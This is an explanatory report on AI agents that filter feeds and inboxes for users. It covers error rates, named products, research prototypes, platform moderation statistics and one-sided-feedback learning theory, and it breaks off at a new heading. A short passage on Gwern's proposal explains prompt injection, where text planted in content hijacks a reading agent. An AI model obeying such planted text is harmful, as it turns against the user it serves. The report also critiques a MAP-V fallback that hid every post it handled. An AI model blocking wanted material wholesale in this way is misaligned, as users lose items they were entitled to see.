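# How AI agents that filter what their users see can fail

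## What is a filtering agent, and why do people want one?

A filtering agent is an AI system that decides, on a user's behalf, which incoming items the user sees and in what form. The items can be social media posts, emails, text messages, phone calls or news stories. Most current designs use a large language model, a program that has been trained on huge amounts of text and can read a message and answer questions about it in ordinary words. People use these agents partly to save time and partly to keep out abuse, scams and manipulation. But the agents can hide things their users wanted, let through things their users did not want, or treat some opinions more harshly than others, and senders can work out how to get past them.

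Email providers have run spam filters for decades, and schools and parents have long blocked websites. In platform moderation, a service removes or demotes content it hosts, under one set of rules for all users. When a social network deletes a post for harassment, the post disappears for everybody, and the network's policy determines whether the deletion was correct. A filtering agent acts for one person under that person's instructions, so two agents can treat the same post in opposite ways and both be right. It can also apply a single instruction across several services, such as a mailbox, a feed and a news site, which no one platform's moderators can do.

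### One post, step by step

Suppose a user tells her agent, "Hide posts that promote cryptocurrencies." A friend then writes on a social network, "Lost £4,000 on a coin my cousin swore by. Here is how the pitch worked."

An agent built as a browser extension can read the post off the page as the feed loads, while an assistant with access to the user's accounts fetches new items at intervals. The agent then gives the post and the rule to a language model. An old keyword filter would have hidden the post if it contained "coin" or "crypto". The language model has to judge whether the post promotes anything, which is harder. Here it should answer no, because the friend is warning people off.

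If the answer had been yes, the agent could have removed the post, covered it with a notice that the user can click through, moved it down the feed, replaced it with a summary, or shown it with a warning. If the user opens a covered post and marks it as fine, the agent can use that feedback to amend the rule, for example to "hide posts that promote cryptocurrencies, but keep warnings about them". She cannot give feedback on a removed post, because she does not know it was there.

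### Counting the errors

A false positive is an item the filter hides but the user would have wanted to see, as the friend's warning would be if the agent hid it. A false negative is an item the filter shows but the user wanted hidden. The table uses a made-up example of a day when 1,000 items arrive, 50 of them unwanted.

| | User wants it hidden | User wants it shown |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent hides it** | 45 (correct) | 19 (false positives) |
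| **Agent shows it** | 5 (false negatives) | 931 (correct) |

The base rate is the share of incoming items that are unwanted, here 5%. Recall is the share of unwanted items that the filter hides, here 45 of 50, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of wanted items that the filter hides, here 19 of 950, or 2%. Precision is the share of hidden items that are unwanted, here 45 of 64, or about 70%.

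A recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2% sound good, yet three in ten of the items this agent hides are ones the user wanted. The reason is that wanted items are so much more common. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false positive rate,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

If *r* and *f* stay the same and the base rate falls to 1%, precision drops to about 31%, and most of what the agent hides is material the user wanted. The same filter can therefore work quite differently for someone who gets constant abuse and someone who gets an occasional nasty message. A maker who advertises only how much rubbish a product catches also leaves out what a buyer most needs to know, which is how much wanted material it hides.

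### What people could use by late 2026

Bouncer, from the AI company Imbue, is a clear example of a filtering agent. Users describe what they don't want to see, and the software removes matching posts from their feeds on X, formerly Twitter. A description can name a mood, such as "arrogance" or "pessimism", as well as a subject (Philipose, 2026, *Bouncer*). Bouncer is available as a Chrome and Firefox extension and as an iPhone app. An open model, Gemma 4 26B-A4B, classifies the posts in Imbue's own data centre, though the company hopes to move that work onto users' laptops and phones.

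Philipose also says that because the user is no longer looking at the removed posts, X's own algorithm should start to send fewer like them after a day or two. He hasn't published a measurement of this effect. If it does happen, X will presumably also send fewer posts like the ones removed by mistake, since its algorithm would treat those as posts the user ignored. Philipose doesn't give an error rate or a number of users.

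Far more people have an always-on assistant, a general agent that works in the background across a person's accounts. Meta launched Muse on 8 September 2026, OpenAI followed with Dots on 29 September, and Anthropic with Claude Duet on 21 October. *Anthropic joins Meta and OpenAI's personal AI assistant race with Duet* (Shao, 2026) reports that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up a Muse agent in about six weeks, and that about a quarter used it on any given day. That is roughly 2.5 million people a day using Muse for any purpose, and we can't tell from this figure how many of them let it sort anything. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict their assistants to paying customers, and the launch reports give no user numbers for either.

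It is less clear how much these products filter than how large their audience is. Duet comes closest to being a filtering agent. Anthropic's *Claude Duet* page describes an agent that handles the user's inbox, calendar and follow-ups and messages the user when something needs attention. It sends a morning briefing and, Shao reports, checks accounts every few hours, because continual checking would soon use up the user's allowance. The briefing is a filter even if the agent deletes nothing, because someone who reads it instead of the inbox doesn't see what it leaves out. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) record that Claude has also been able to organise email in Microsoft 365 since July, once an administrator has switched the feature on.

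There is less information about Dots. *OpenAI debuts dots, its assistant to take on Muse* (Fried, 2026) describes an agent that works toward a goal within boundaries set by the user. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) adds that a Dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps, that its unprompted background research uses read-only tools, and that "Custom Rules" can block particular actions or require approval for them. Those rules govern what the agent does, not what the user sees. Neither article mentions sorting mail or news, and Shao does not say what Muse leaves out when it goes through someone's messages. Bouncer is the only one of the four whose main purpose is to filter, though a user could ask any of the other three to pick out what matters.

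### The case for handing it over

Before Philipose built a filter, he gave up X's "For You" tab, where an algorithm picks the posts. The feed had worn him down, and he felt happier without it. But he also lost touch with local election news and with events where he had made friends, which the feed had been finding for him.

*Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used* (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) makes a general argument from that predicament. On the large platforms, a program gathers candidate posts and ranks them by a score that combines predicted engagement (clicks, likes, reposts) with survey results and policy checks. This system needs constant surveillance, because it learns what a post is about and what a user likes by tracking what millions of people do. It also favours the largest platforms, since more users bring more data and better rankings. It gives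 users few controls beyond muting a word or scrolling differently for weeks.

Their most telling complaint is that behaviour reveals only some of people's preferences. They distinguish revealed preferences, the choices people make among the options in front of them, from considered preferences, the choices people would make with better information, more options and enough self-control. Plenty of people deplore online outrage but click on it anyway, so a feed that learns from clicks will keep showing it to them. The distinction also matters for the error table, because whether an item counts as "wanted" depends on whose judgment is used, and the same user may judge it differently at different times.

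Lazar and colleagues think that going back to a feed in plain time order would demand too much of readers who follow many accounts. Another proposal, middleware, would let outside companies rank a platform's posts for its users. Lazar and colleagues argue that it has mostly stalled because platforms keep the behavioural data to themselves. A language model does not need that data, because it can judge a post by reading it and can take the user's goals as sentences. An agent built on one could collect items from several networks, mailing lists and research archives into a single feed. The user could ask why something appeared, edit the instruction responsible, or overrule the choice. People who wanted to run their own recommender used to need extra data to personalise it. The method in Sato's *AgentRecommender* (2026) relies instead on what a language-model agent already contains and can look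 up.

Lazar and colleagues accept that the evidence on whether recommenders cause polarisation and abuse is mixed. They claim only that agents could avoid the particular faults their paper describes, and they say the decisive test is to build full systems and evaluate them.

In *InstructAgent*, Xu, Ning and colleagues (2025) built a partial filtering agent, originally called iAgent. They call it a shield because the user sees the platform's recommendations only after the agent has reordered them. One component reads the user's instruction, writes down relevant background knowledge and decides whether to look anything up. Another uses this information to reorder the list. Language models sometimes invent or drop entries when they rewrite a list, so the agent checks the new list against the original and tries again if the entries don't match. A fuller version also keeps a profile of the user.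 It predicts which of two items the user chose, then revises the profile using the correct answer and any review the user wrote.

The researchers tested the agent on records from Amazon (books, and films and television), Goodreads and Yelp. They gave it lists of ten items, nine of them random, and it had to pick the one the user had actually gone on to choose. On Amazon books, the fuller version ranked the right item first 35% of the time. EasyRec, the strongest rival method, did so 31% of the time, and three methods that saw only the sequence of past choices did so about 11% of the time, barely above chance. Across all four datasets, the agent beat EasyRec by an average of 16.6%. Xu and colleagues also planted "advertisements" in the lists. The agent filtered 77% of them on Amazon books and 88% on Yelp, judged at the top place in the list, compared with 68% and 76% for EasyRec.

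That is decent evidence that a written instruction helps, but GPT-4o-mini, not a live user, wrote each instruction, using the user's review of the item the agent had to find. The researchers screened out the most revealing instructions, but any method that could read the rest still had an advantage. The result is much weaker evidence that the agent protects users, because the advertisements were items from another catalogue, such as a film among the books, and a real advertiser would try harder to blend in. The agent also reorders items rather than hiding them, so the test gives no false positive rate.

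In *Guardian Angels*, the essayist Gwern (2025) wants a filtering agent mainly for protection. He kept phoning his great-aunt to ask whether he could borrow her driveway, but her voicemail was always full. Her daughter eventually explained that this was deliberate. There were so many phone scams that the great-aunt no longer trusted herself to handle her own calls, so her daughter screened every call. Gwern worries that he will soon be in the same position. He already struggles to spot machine-written filler, and he expects attackers to use ever stronger models to commit targeted fraud and to create networks of fake sources that back each other up. He proposes an agent that screens all of a person's messages.

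Gwern proposes a "guardian angel", a language model that would train continually on one person's writing, mail and answers until it could predict what that person would want. He argues that an ordinary chatbot will serve whoever's text is in front of it. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which someone places text in content so that a language model reading it treats it as an instruction. He speculates that a model with a single, fixed owner would treat a strange demand in an email much as a sensible person does. When unsure, it would ask its owner and train on the answer, so that it need not ask the same question again. Gwern wants the questions to dwindle to a few hard ones a day but not to stop, because he would not trust an agent that never asks.

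This is a proposal, and Gwern rates his confidence in it as only "possible". In mid-2026 he knew of no product that came close, thought a designer should plan for a cost of more than $1,000 a month, and was exploring a first prototype on his own writings. The story about the great-aunt also shows a drawback of screening. Gwern's call was a false positive, an honest relative whom the screening kept out, and he got his answer only because he could ring the daughter.

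### What the proponents expect to go wrong

Lazar and colleagues consider many objections to their own idea. One is that an agent that follows stated goals needs somebody to state them, and many people prefer a feed that takes no effort. They concede that there is "no easy solution" to this beyond careful interface design. Another is that when they wrote, in mid-2025, language models had not yet been shown to keep a steady picture of what a person values over a long period. They also accept that no current agent is immune to prompt injection, and that a hijacked agent would have a detailed model of the person it should protect. They worry less about users sealing themselves off from other views, since people can already do that and mostly do not. That reply seems to assume that users would narrow what they see on purpose, but a filter could also narrow it through small, unintended errors.

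Gwern's design in particular puts users' privacy at risk, because an agent that has read everything a person ever wrote holds extremely sensitive data. He considers ordinary cloud hosting in the United States inadequate for it, since data held by a third party has little legal protection there, and would use tamper-proof servers with encrypted links instead. He also fears, as do Lazar and colleagues, that such agents could end up serving the companies that supply them.

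In tests by Xu and colleagues, the version with a user profile ranked items best but also garbled its lists most often, because it had more text to process and lost parts of the original. An item lost this way is a false positive that none of the user's rules caused. The checking step cut such errors at least twentyfold. The agent also did worse for the most active fifth of users than for everyone else (33% against 38% correct first choices on Amazon books). The researchers blame the same weakness with long texts, which means a longer history can make the filter worse. They add that their feedback was a single right answer each time, without the continuing back-and-forth that a real user would provide.

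Some people already have Duet, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can misread urgency and miss things that arrive between check-ins, according to *Claude Duet looks like an inbox with a conscience*, by the blogger claudenews (2026). *What Claude Duet means for your workday* (Owen, 2026) reports that Duet asks for approval before big steps such as payments and deletions. This guards against unwanted deletions, but not against Duet leaving a message in the inbox without including it in the morning briefing.

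## How often do filters hide what they should have shown?

When unwanted items are rare, most of what a filter hides can be material the user wanted. Suppose 1,000 posts arrive and the user wants 20 of them hidden. A filter with a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 5% hides 19 of those 20 and 49 of the other 980, so 72% of the posts it hides are ones the user wanted (a precision of 28%). Its maker could truthfully call it 95% accurate, because it handles 950 of the 1,000 posts correctly, but a filter that hid nothing would be 98% accurate.

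The table applies this filter to streams of 10,000 items with different base rates.

| Base rate | Rightly hidden | Wrongly hidden | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 950 | 450 | 68% |
| 5% | 475 | 475 | 50% |
| 2% | 190 | 490 | 28% |
| 1% | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 0.1% | about 10 | about 500 | 2% |

A spam filter with ordinary error rates can fill its junk folder almost entirely with junk because the mailbox is full of it, which puts this case near the top of the table. A feed in which the user wants to avoid one rare kind of post belongs near the bottom.

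To reach 90% precision at a 2% base rate, the filter could wrongly hide only about two posts for every 19 it correctly hides. Its false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.2%. Better recall would hardly help. If the filter caught all 20 unwanted posts, its precision would rise only from 28% to 29%.

Mistakes also add up across rules. Someone with ten narrow rules, each of which wrongly hides 0.5% of wanted posts, loses about 5% of them if the mistakes fall on different posts.

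### What Meta measures

In December 2024, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, was removing millions of pieces of content a day and estimated that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes, which means a precision of 80% to 90% (*Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025*, 2025). The estimate left out Meta's actions against large-scale spam attacks. Including them would probably have raised the precision, if bulk spam is easier to recognise than harassment.

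In January 2025 Meta announced that it would allow more speech and try to make fewer mistakes. It kept automatic detection for illegal and severe violations, but for milder ones it began to rely more on users to report a post before it acted. Apart from any effect on how much Meta removes, this should improve precision for the reason the table illustrates. People seldom report posts they don't object to, so the base rate of violations is higher among reported posts than in the feed as a whole. The same classifier will therefore be wrong about a smaller share of the posts it flags.

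By mid-2025, Meta had cut its enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75% on a weekly basis, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). This appears to refer to the number of mistakes, which also falls when a company removes less. Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a better guide. At the end of June 2026 it averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram worldwide, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), so about one removal in every eleven or twelve was a mistake.

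Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes how Meta estimates how accurately it applies its own rules. Reviewers take samples of removed content and label each item again as violating the rules or not. Sometimes two people label the same item, and a third settles disagreements. The samples cover most enforcement actions but not all. Because the reviewers work from Meta's rules, a removal counts as correct even if the rule is too broad or readers would have liked to see the post. For a filtering agent, such a removal would count as a false positive.

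Meta removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of pieces of content that people produced on its two platforms in the third quarter of 2025, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that the company removed less than 0.1% of all content by mistake. This is compatible with a precision of 91%, because precision is a share of removals rather than of all content. If a company removes 1% of all content and 9% of those removals are mistakes, it wrongly removes 0.09% of all content. Such a small percentage can still mean many mistakes, since 0.1% of 100 billion is 100 million.

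Since nearly all content is acceptable, Meta's false positive rate is also at most about 0.1%, one-fiftieth of the 5% for the imaginary filter above. Meta needs a rate that low because the content it tries to remove is so rare. It estimated that the prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook, roughly their share of views, was 0.07% to 0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. That estimate covers what remains after removals.

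These averages can hide periods when a filter makes many more mistakes. In late 2025, a bug more than doubled the number of Meta's false positives for what the company calls a very brief period. Meta could detect this because it pays people to check samples of its removals. An agent that filters for one person has no such reviewers, so the user would have to check what it hides.

### Why reversed decisions are not an error rate

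Much larger figures come from appeals. The Digital Services Act, the European Union's law on the duties of online platforms, lets users challenge decisions about their posts and accounts. In two years, platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions users appealed to them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Users can also take a dispute to an independent body. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed.

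A reversal rate of a third or half doesn't mean that a platform is wrong that often, because people choose which decisions to appeal. Suppose two platforms each remove 1,000 posts. The careful one makes 80 mistakes, and the careless one makes 400. On the careful platform, 26 of the 80 wronged users appeal, along with 24 of the 920 who did break the rules. On the careless platform, where appealing is a nuisance, 26 of the 400 wronged users appeal, along with 24 of the other 600. Both platforms receive 50 appeals and reverse 26 of them, or 52%, so nobody could tell from the appeals that the careful platform has a precision of 92% and the careless one 60%.

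More generally, let *e* be the share of removals that are mistakes, *a* the chance that a wronged author appeals, and *c* the chance that a rightly sanctioned author appeals. If the reviewer always decides correctly,

reversal rate = *ea* / (*ea* + *c*(1 − *e*)).

This equals *e* only when *a* and *c* are the same, which is unlikely because people with a good case have more reason to appeal. The formula also covers only authors who know their post was removed. Readers who would have liked the post do not appeal, because they never learn that it existed.

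Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that rules on disputes between users and platforms, received more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, about 12,400 of them within its remit, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It made more than 10,200 decisions. In 72% of them, it found for the user by default because the platform had not supplied the content within 30 days. In nearly 600 cases its staff could look at a removed post, and they overturned the removal 52% of the time. Including defaults, 88% of all decisions went in the user's favour, but that figure mostly reflects how seldom platforms cooperate. The 52% figure is also biased, because the platforms in effect chose which cases the centre could examine.

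Appeals Centre Europe also hears complaints about posts that platforms left up. It overturned 63% of those decisions, a higher share than for removals. Individuals and campaigning organisations choose which posts to complain about, and presumably choose bad ones, so the higher rate doesn't show that platforms wrongly leave posts up more often than they wrongly remove them.

Counts of restored posts have a similar weakness. Meta restores content when circumstances change as well as when its original decision was wrong, and it sometimes corrects mistakes nobody has appealed, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* pages. Measuring the error rate reliably requires a random sample of decisions, including those that drew no complaint, and a judge who did not make them.

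### School filters and British age checks

A US federal law of 2000 requires schools that want subsidised internet access to keep obscene or harmful images from their pupils. The Markup's *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn* (2024) draws on records from 16 school districts in 11 states, whose filters logged more than 1.9 billion blocks in a month. Many of those blocks were ones the districts intended, and the total includes single page elements such as advertisements, so it doesn't measure how often the filters made mistakes.

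In the 13 districts that disclosed which categories of website their filters blocked, the filters most often blocked games and social media. Pornography and nudity were not among the ten most blocked categories in any of those districts. Filtering companies sort websites into categories, and districts choose which categories to block without a full list of what each contains, because the companies treat that information as proprietary. In Forsyth County, Georgia, the filter blocked videos about Picasso, a physics lesson and children's songs about the days of the week. In Fort Worth, Texas, the filter blocked sites that it had itself labelled as education about 3,800 times in two days of records. Some districts blocked suicide-prevention sites meant for gay and transgender teenagers.

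Some of these blocks result from district policy, not software errors. Officials in two districts told The Markup that they block whatever has no clear educational purpose and make exceptions on request. The software may therefore classify a page correctly and still block something a pupil needs. Similarly, a user who tells a personal agent "no politics" could miss a notice that the local polling station has moved.

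The closest figure to an error rate comes from a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group. Nearly three-quarters of students said web filters made it hard to complete assignments, and 57% of teachers agreed. The survey counts people who have run into the problem, so it doesn't show what share of pages filters wrongly block. In The Markup's *Online censorship in schools is more pervasive than expected, new data shows* (2025), the centre's Elizabeth Laird calls the filtering "subjective and unchecked".

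Some administrators are more satisfied, including the technology chief in Manatee County, Florida, who said that the main filters now categorise the web well and that few teachers ask him to unblock anything. But ten of the 16 districts, including Manatee, gave students no way to appeal, and three others accepted requests only through a teacher. Because complaining is so difficult, the low number of complaints is weak evidence that the filters make few mistakes.

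A more recent case comes from Britain, where the Online Safety Act has since 25 July 2025 required services to protect children from pornography, material that encourages self-harm, and other harmful content. Services do this partly by hiding posts from anyone who has not proved their age, so adults who skip the check see the version meant for children. Within days, the BBC's *Some Gaza and Ukraine posts blocked under new age checks* reported that X had restricted a video of a man in Gaza searching rubble for his family, though it showed no bodies or graphic images. X had also restricted a clip of an unmanned drone exploding in the air, a Goya painting, and a speech in Parliament that anyone could watch on Parliament's website. Reddit required age checks for some groups that discuss the wars in Ukraine and Gaza.

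These examples show that the mistakes happen but not how common they are, because the reporters went looking for errors. The BBC says it is unclear how many posts of public interest the companies had restricted. It also found that X now hid much of its violent and pornographic material from unverified accounts, so the filters were hiding some of what they were meant to hide. The number of people affected could be large, since up to 37% of X's users and 59% of Reddit's browse without logging in.

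Services may over-block partly because letting harmful material through risks a fine of up to 10% of their worldwide revenue. In *Briefing*, written for the Open Rights Group, a British digital rights campaign, Baker and Killock (2025) argue that the Act's duty to "have particular regard" to free expression is weak by comparison. They add that the definitions of harm are vague, so the safest course is to restrict anything doubtful. Ofcom, the regulator, has warned companies that it could also fine them for breaching freedom of speech. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics told the BBC that companies might become more accurate with practice, but that some might be over-blocking on purpose to discredit the law.

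A year of enforcing the Online Safety Act has produced more data on whether age checks keep children out than on what the checks wrongly hide. According to Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026), 32 services carried out more than 69 million age checks between July and December 2025. The report's overview covers children's access to pornography and the reliability of the checks, but does not count lawful posts hidden from adults. In *Unintended consequences of the Online Safety Act for lawful participation*, evidence to a House of Lords inquiry, Irandoost and Parry point out that the Act requires services to let users complain about restrictions that automated tools impose. Counts of those complaints would have the same weakness as counts of appeals. Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, describes supporters who think enforcement is too timid and critics who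 think the Act's design leads to over-removal.

A company that sells a filtering agent could face a milder form of the same pressure. A customer is likely to complain about losing money to a scam that the agent let through, but probably not about missing a newsletter that it hid.

### An agent that applies the user's own rules

The figures so far concern rules that a company, a school or a government imposed. In *Transparent and Controllable Recommendation Filtering via Multimodal Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) counted the false positives of MAP-V, an agent that applies rules its users wrote themselves. MAP-V is a browser extension for the Chinese platforms Zhihu, which carries mostly questions, answers and articles, and Xiaohongshu, which is built around pictures and short videos.

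A MAP-V user describes an annoyance in ordinary words, and a language model drafts a rule for the user to edit or confirm. Each rule has a weight between −1 and 1, negative for posts to hide and positive for posts to allow or recommend. When a post with a picture arrives, a vision model describes the picture's lighting and composition, then its people, objects and written words, then its overall style. The vision model must leave a field empty rather than guess, and it does not apply the user's rules.

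Another language model, the judge, then receives the post's title, preview text and tags, the description of the picture, and the rules. It may hide the post only if it can point to words in the post, or features in the picture's description, that match a rule. If the match depends on an inference, the judge must let the post through. A hidden post stays in the feed under a translucent cover, with the reason for hiding it and an undo button.

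The researchers wanted above all to prevent over-association, in which a filter applies a user's specific dislike to harmless material on a related subject. In their example, a user objects to "the anxiety caused by technology promotion", and the filter hides an introduction to a framework for understanding how technology evolves, although the article and the complaint share only the topic of technology. A keyword filter makes a cruder version of this mistake. A language model's ability to notice how ideas relate helps it recognise a disguised advertisement, but also lets it find connections that the user never meant.

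For the main test, Zhang and colleagues collected 473 posts that they expected to confuse a filter. Some used words from a forbidden subject innocently, some differed from unwanted posts only in emotional tone, and 38 paired a picture with text that didn't match it. Two experts labeled 92 posts as unwanted and 381 as acceptable. The text-only model in the table reproduces an earlier filter called DiscomfortFilter.

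| System | Unwanted posts hidden (of 92) | Acceptable posts hidden (of 381) | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 19 | 63 | 17% | 23% |
| Text-only language model | 68 | 202 | 53% | 25% |
| Single model, text and pictures | 80 | 324 | 85% | 20% |
| MAP-V without pictures | 13 | 6 | 2% | 68% |
| MAP-V | 80 | 52 | 14% | 61% |

The text-only model hid more than half of the acceptable posts. A single model that also saw the pictures caught 12 more unwanted posts but hid 85% of the acceptable ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to speculation by the model. A photograph contains dozens of details, and a model checking them against the rule can nearly always find one that seems to fit.

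MAP-V caught just as many unwanted posts as the single model and hid 52 acceptable ones instead of 324. This is plausibly because the vision model isn't looking for a violation when it writes its description and the judge can't add details of its own, but the experiment doesn't isolate that explanation. The judge also had strict instructions to ignore anything it could only infer, and the paper doesn't mention whether the single model had the same instructions. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the instructions rather than from separating description from judgement.

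The version of MAP-V without pictures supports that suspicion. It wrongly hid only six posts, but it missed 79 of the 92 it should have caught. The likelier reason seems to be that the strict judge needs explicit evidence to hide a post, and the description of the picture usually supplies it. The researchers instead attribute the misses to posts whose pictures contradict their text, but only 15 of the 92 unwanted posts were of that kind, and the older text-only model caught 11 of those 15.

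Even the full system made mistakes that a person would probably avoid. One user had a rule to block flame wars and hostility between the sexes, and MAP-V hid a post about the film *Barbie* whose author complained about the pointless flame wars in the comments. This is the same kind of mistake as hiding a friend's warning about a cryptocurrency scam under a rule against promoting cryptocurrencies.

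None of these percentages would hold in an ordinary feed. The acceptable posts were unusually confusing, which raises the false positive rate. But 19% of the posts were unwanted, a much higher share than most people's feeds would have, which raises precision. If MAP-V had the same error rates in a feed where 2% of posts were unwanted, its precision would be about 12%. The comparison between systems is more informative than any one score because all of them were tested on the same posts.

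The right answers are also uncertain. Before discussing their disagreements, the two experts agreed on 79% of the posts. They disagreed on 100, more than the 92 they finally marked for hiding. Because most posts were acceptable, they would have agreed on about 70% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), was 0.303.

One of those 92 was an article about whether RAG, a technique that lets a language model look things up, is still useful. It counted as unwanted because its picture showed an unrelated anime character. A reader who follows the subject might still have wanted to see it. The experts were judging for three invented users, and a real user could have settled such cases by saying what they wanted.

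### Seven days with real users

Zhang and colleagues then gave MAP-V to 19 people, who used it on their own feeds for seven days. It processed 66,603 posts and hid 5,103 of them, or about 8%, under 746 rules. The researchers report a precision of 96%, compared with 61% in the earlier test.

The researchers did not want participants to have to label posts full-time, so they inferred the errors from what participants did. A block counted as a false positive if a user appealed against it or undid it, and as correct if nobody appealed. Each new rule a user added counted as a missed post. Users appealed against 181 blocks, or 3.5% of the total, so the precision was calculated as 96.5%.

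This method counts only the mistakes that users noticed and appealed. Someone scrolling past a covered post has little reason to open it, and the paper does not report how many covered posts people opened. If users opened a quarter of them, chosen more or less at random, and appealed every mistake they found, there would have been about 724 mistakes and the true precision would be 86%. If they opened a tenth, the precision would be about 65%. The 181 appeals are best read as the minimum number of mistakes, and even that assumes no one appealed by accident or on a whim.

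MAP-V hid a smaller share of acceptable posts in ordinary use than among the confusing posts, which is somewhat reassuring. Even if all 5,103 of its blocks in ordinary use had been wrong, its false positive rate would have been only about 8%, compared with 14% on the confusing posts.

The researchers defend their method by saying that a random audit after the trial confirmed that the logs closely matched the system's true performance. A random audit is the right remedy, since it would include blocks nobody had questioned. But they don't report how many blocks they checked or how many they found to be wrong, so the audit can't support a precision of 96%.

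They also argue that the errors are easy to repair because a few bad rules cause them, and they write that a single rule generated 42.86% of appeals. In their appendix, however, 42.86% is the appeal rate for that one rule, which hid 42 posts, and users appealed against 18 of them. Those 18 were about 10% of all 181 appeals. The ten rules that the appendix lists for their high appeal rates account for only 38. More than half of all the rules hid at most two posts in the week, so users had very little chance to notice if one was wrong.

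The agent's backup system can be used to test the assumption that silence means approval. When the main model in the cloud failed to respond, a simpler program on the user's side compared the picture with the rules and was supposed to hide the post if the two were similar enough. It hid all 212 posts it handled. Zhang and colleagues present this as deliberate caution, intended to ensure that protection never lapses.

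The main model hid 8% of the posts it handled. If the backup handled the usual mix of posts, about 17 of the 212 it hid deserved hiding and about 195 did not. The estimate of 195 would be too high if the logs used another heading for posts that the backup let through, but the researchers describe a block rate of 100%. Users appealed against 13 of the 212, so the trial's scoring method gave the backup a precision of 94%.

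## Why do wrongly hidden items go unnoticed?

People can complain only about mistakes they notice, which may be why MAP-V's users appealed against so few of the posts that its backup program hid. A user who asked her agent to hide insults can report one that it shows her, but if it wrongly hides a message from an old friend, she doesn't know there is anything to report. The agent therefore gets feedback only on the items it let through.

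Many filters let users check hidden items. Virus Bulletin's *More than 50% of users regularly double-check for false positive spam filtering* (2008) describes a poll of more than 1,000 visitors to a computer security website, in which 52% said they regularly checked their spam folder for lost mail and 12% said they never did. These figures may overstate how often most people check, because they are self-reported and people who read about computer security are probably more careful than most.

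Records of what people actually do suggest that they check less. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two trials at Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. In the first, Nextdoor hid offensive comments and gave users a switch on each post to bring them back. Users flipped it in fewer than 1% of the cases where it appeared.

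Users' silence about wrongly hidden items is easily mistaken for approval. In *The War Against Spam*, an account of Gmail's spam filter, Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen treat the fact that users rarely check their spam folder as a sign of high precision. They later complain that many users hardly ever look in the folder to report false positives, which makes it hard to assemble reliable training data. The filter may well have been precise, but the lack of checking doesn't show it, because someone who never opens the folder behaves the same way whether it contains one lost message or fifty.

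### Apple tasting

*Apple tasting* (Helmbold, Littlestone and Long, 2000) models the problem mathematically. Apples arrive one at a time, and a taster must either bite each one or throw it away. The taster can err by biting a rotten apple or discarding a good one, but learns whether an apple is rotten only by biting it. For a filter, biting corresponds to showing an item and discarding to hiding it.

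The three researchers found a way to adapt a learner designed for full feedback so that it can work with one-sided feedback. Suppose that with full feedback the learner would wrongly show at most *s* unwanted items and wrongly hide at most *h* wanted ones. According to Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, the adapted learner can expect to make at most

*s* + 2√(*Th*)

mistakes over *T* items. The second term is the price of random checks. Let *p* be the chance that the learner shows an item it would otherwise hide. Over *T* items, these checks expose the user to at most *pT* extra unwanted items. Each mistaken belief that leads the learner to hide wanted items lasts, on average, for about 1/*p* such items before a check exposes it, so these beliefs cost about *h*/*p* mistakes in total. The sum *pT* + *h*/*p* is smallest when *p* = √(*h*/*T*), and it then equals 2√(*Th*).

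For example, take a learner that with full feedback would wrongly show 10 items and wrongly hide 4. With one-sided feedback over 10,000 items, the limit on its mistakes rises from 14 to 410. The learner would release 2% of the items it wanted to hide, to check whether they were unwanted. Up to 200 of its mistakes would be unwanted items released as checks, and about 200 more would be wanted items it hid before a check corrected it. Over a million items, the limit rises to 4,010 mistakes but falls from 4.1% to 0.4% of all items, because it grows more slowly than the number of items.

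Raman and colleagues give two examples that apply well to filters. One user wants everything except a single newsletter. The agent can show her everything until she complains, making only one mistake. Another user wants messages from only one of an unlimited number of senders, and the agent doesn't know which one. With full feedback this is just as easy, since one correction identifies the sender. With one-sided feedback, an agent that hides everything never finds the sender, and even the best agent's expected number of mistakes grows with √*T*. Learning is therefore much harder for an agent that hides by default than for one that shows by default.

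These results assume that the user's wishes follow some consistent rule. If they don't, the agent's mistakes are compared with those of the best single rule it could have followed. Raman and colleagues proved that the agent's extra mistakes still grow only slightly faster than √*T* at worst. This holds for rules simple enough to learn with full feedback.

The checks don't have to be random. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) proves that if a consistent rule separates good items from bad, a learner following a fixed procedure can learn anything a randomised one can, though with a somewhat weaker guarantee. The fixed procedure still has to show some items that the learner suspects are bad. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a learner that can choose the order in which it judges a batch of items, as an agent could with a morning's mail. This learner also gets no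 feedback on the items it rejects.

When no one checks the hidden items, a filter gets one-sided feedback. According to the abstract of *Practical learning from one-sided feedback*, this "can cripple" classical programs that adjust only after a mistake. One example is a spam filter whose users never look at the mail it catches. This probably happens because the program is corrected only for showing items it should have hidden, so every correction makes it stricter.

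### Selective labels

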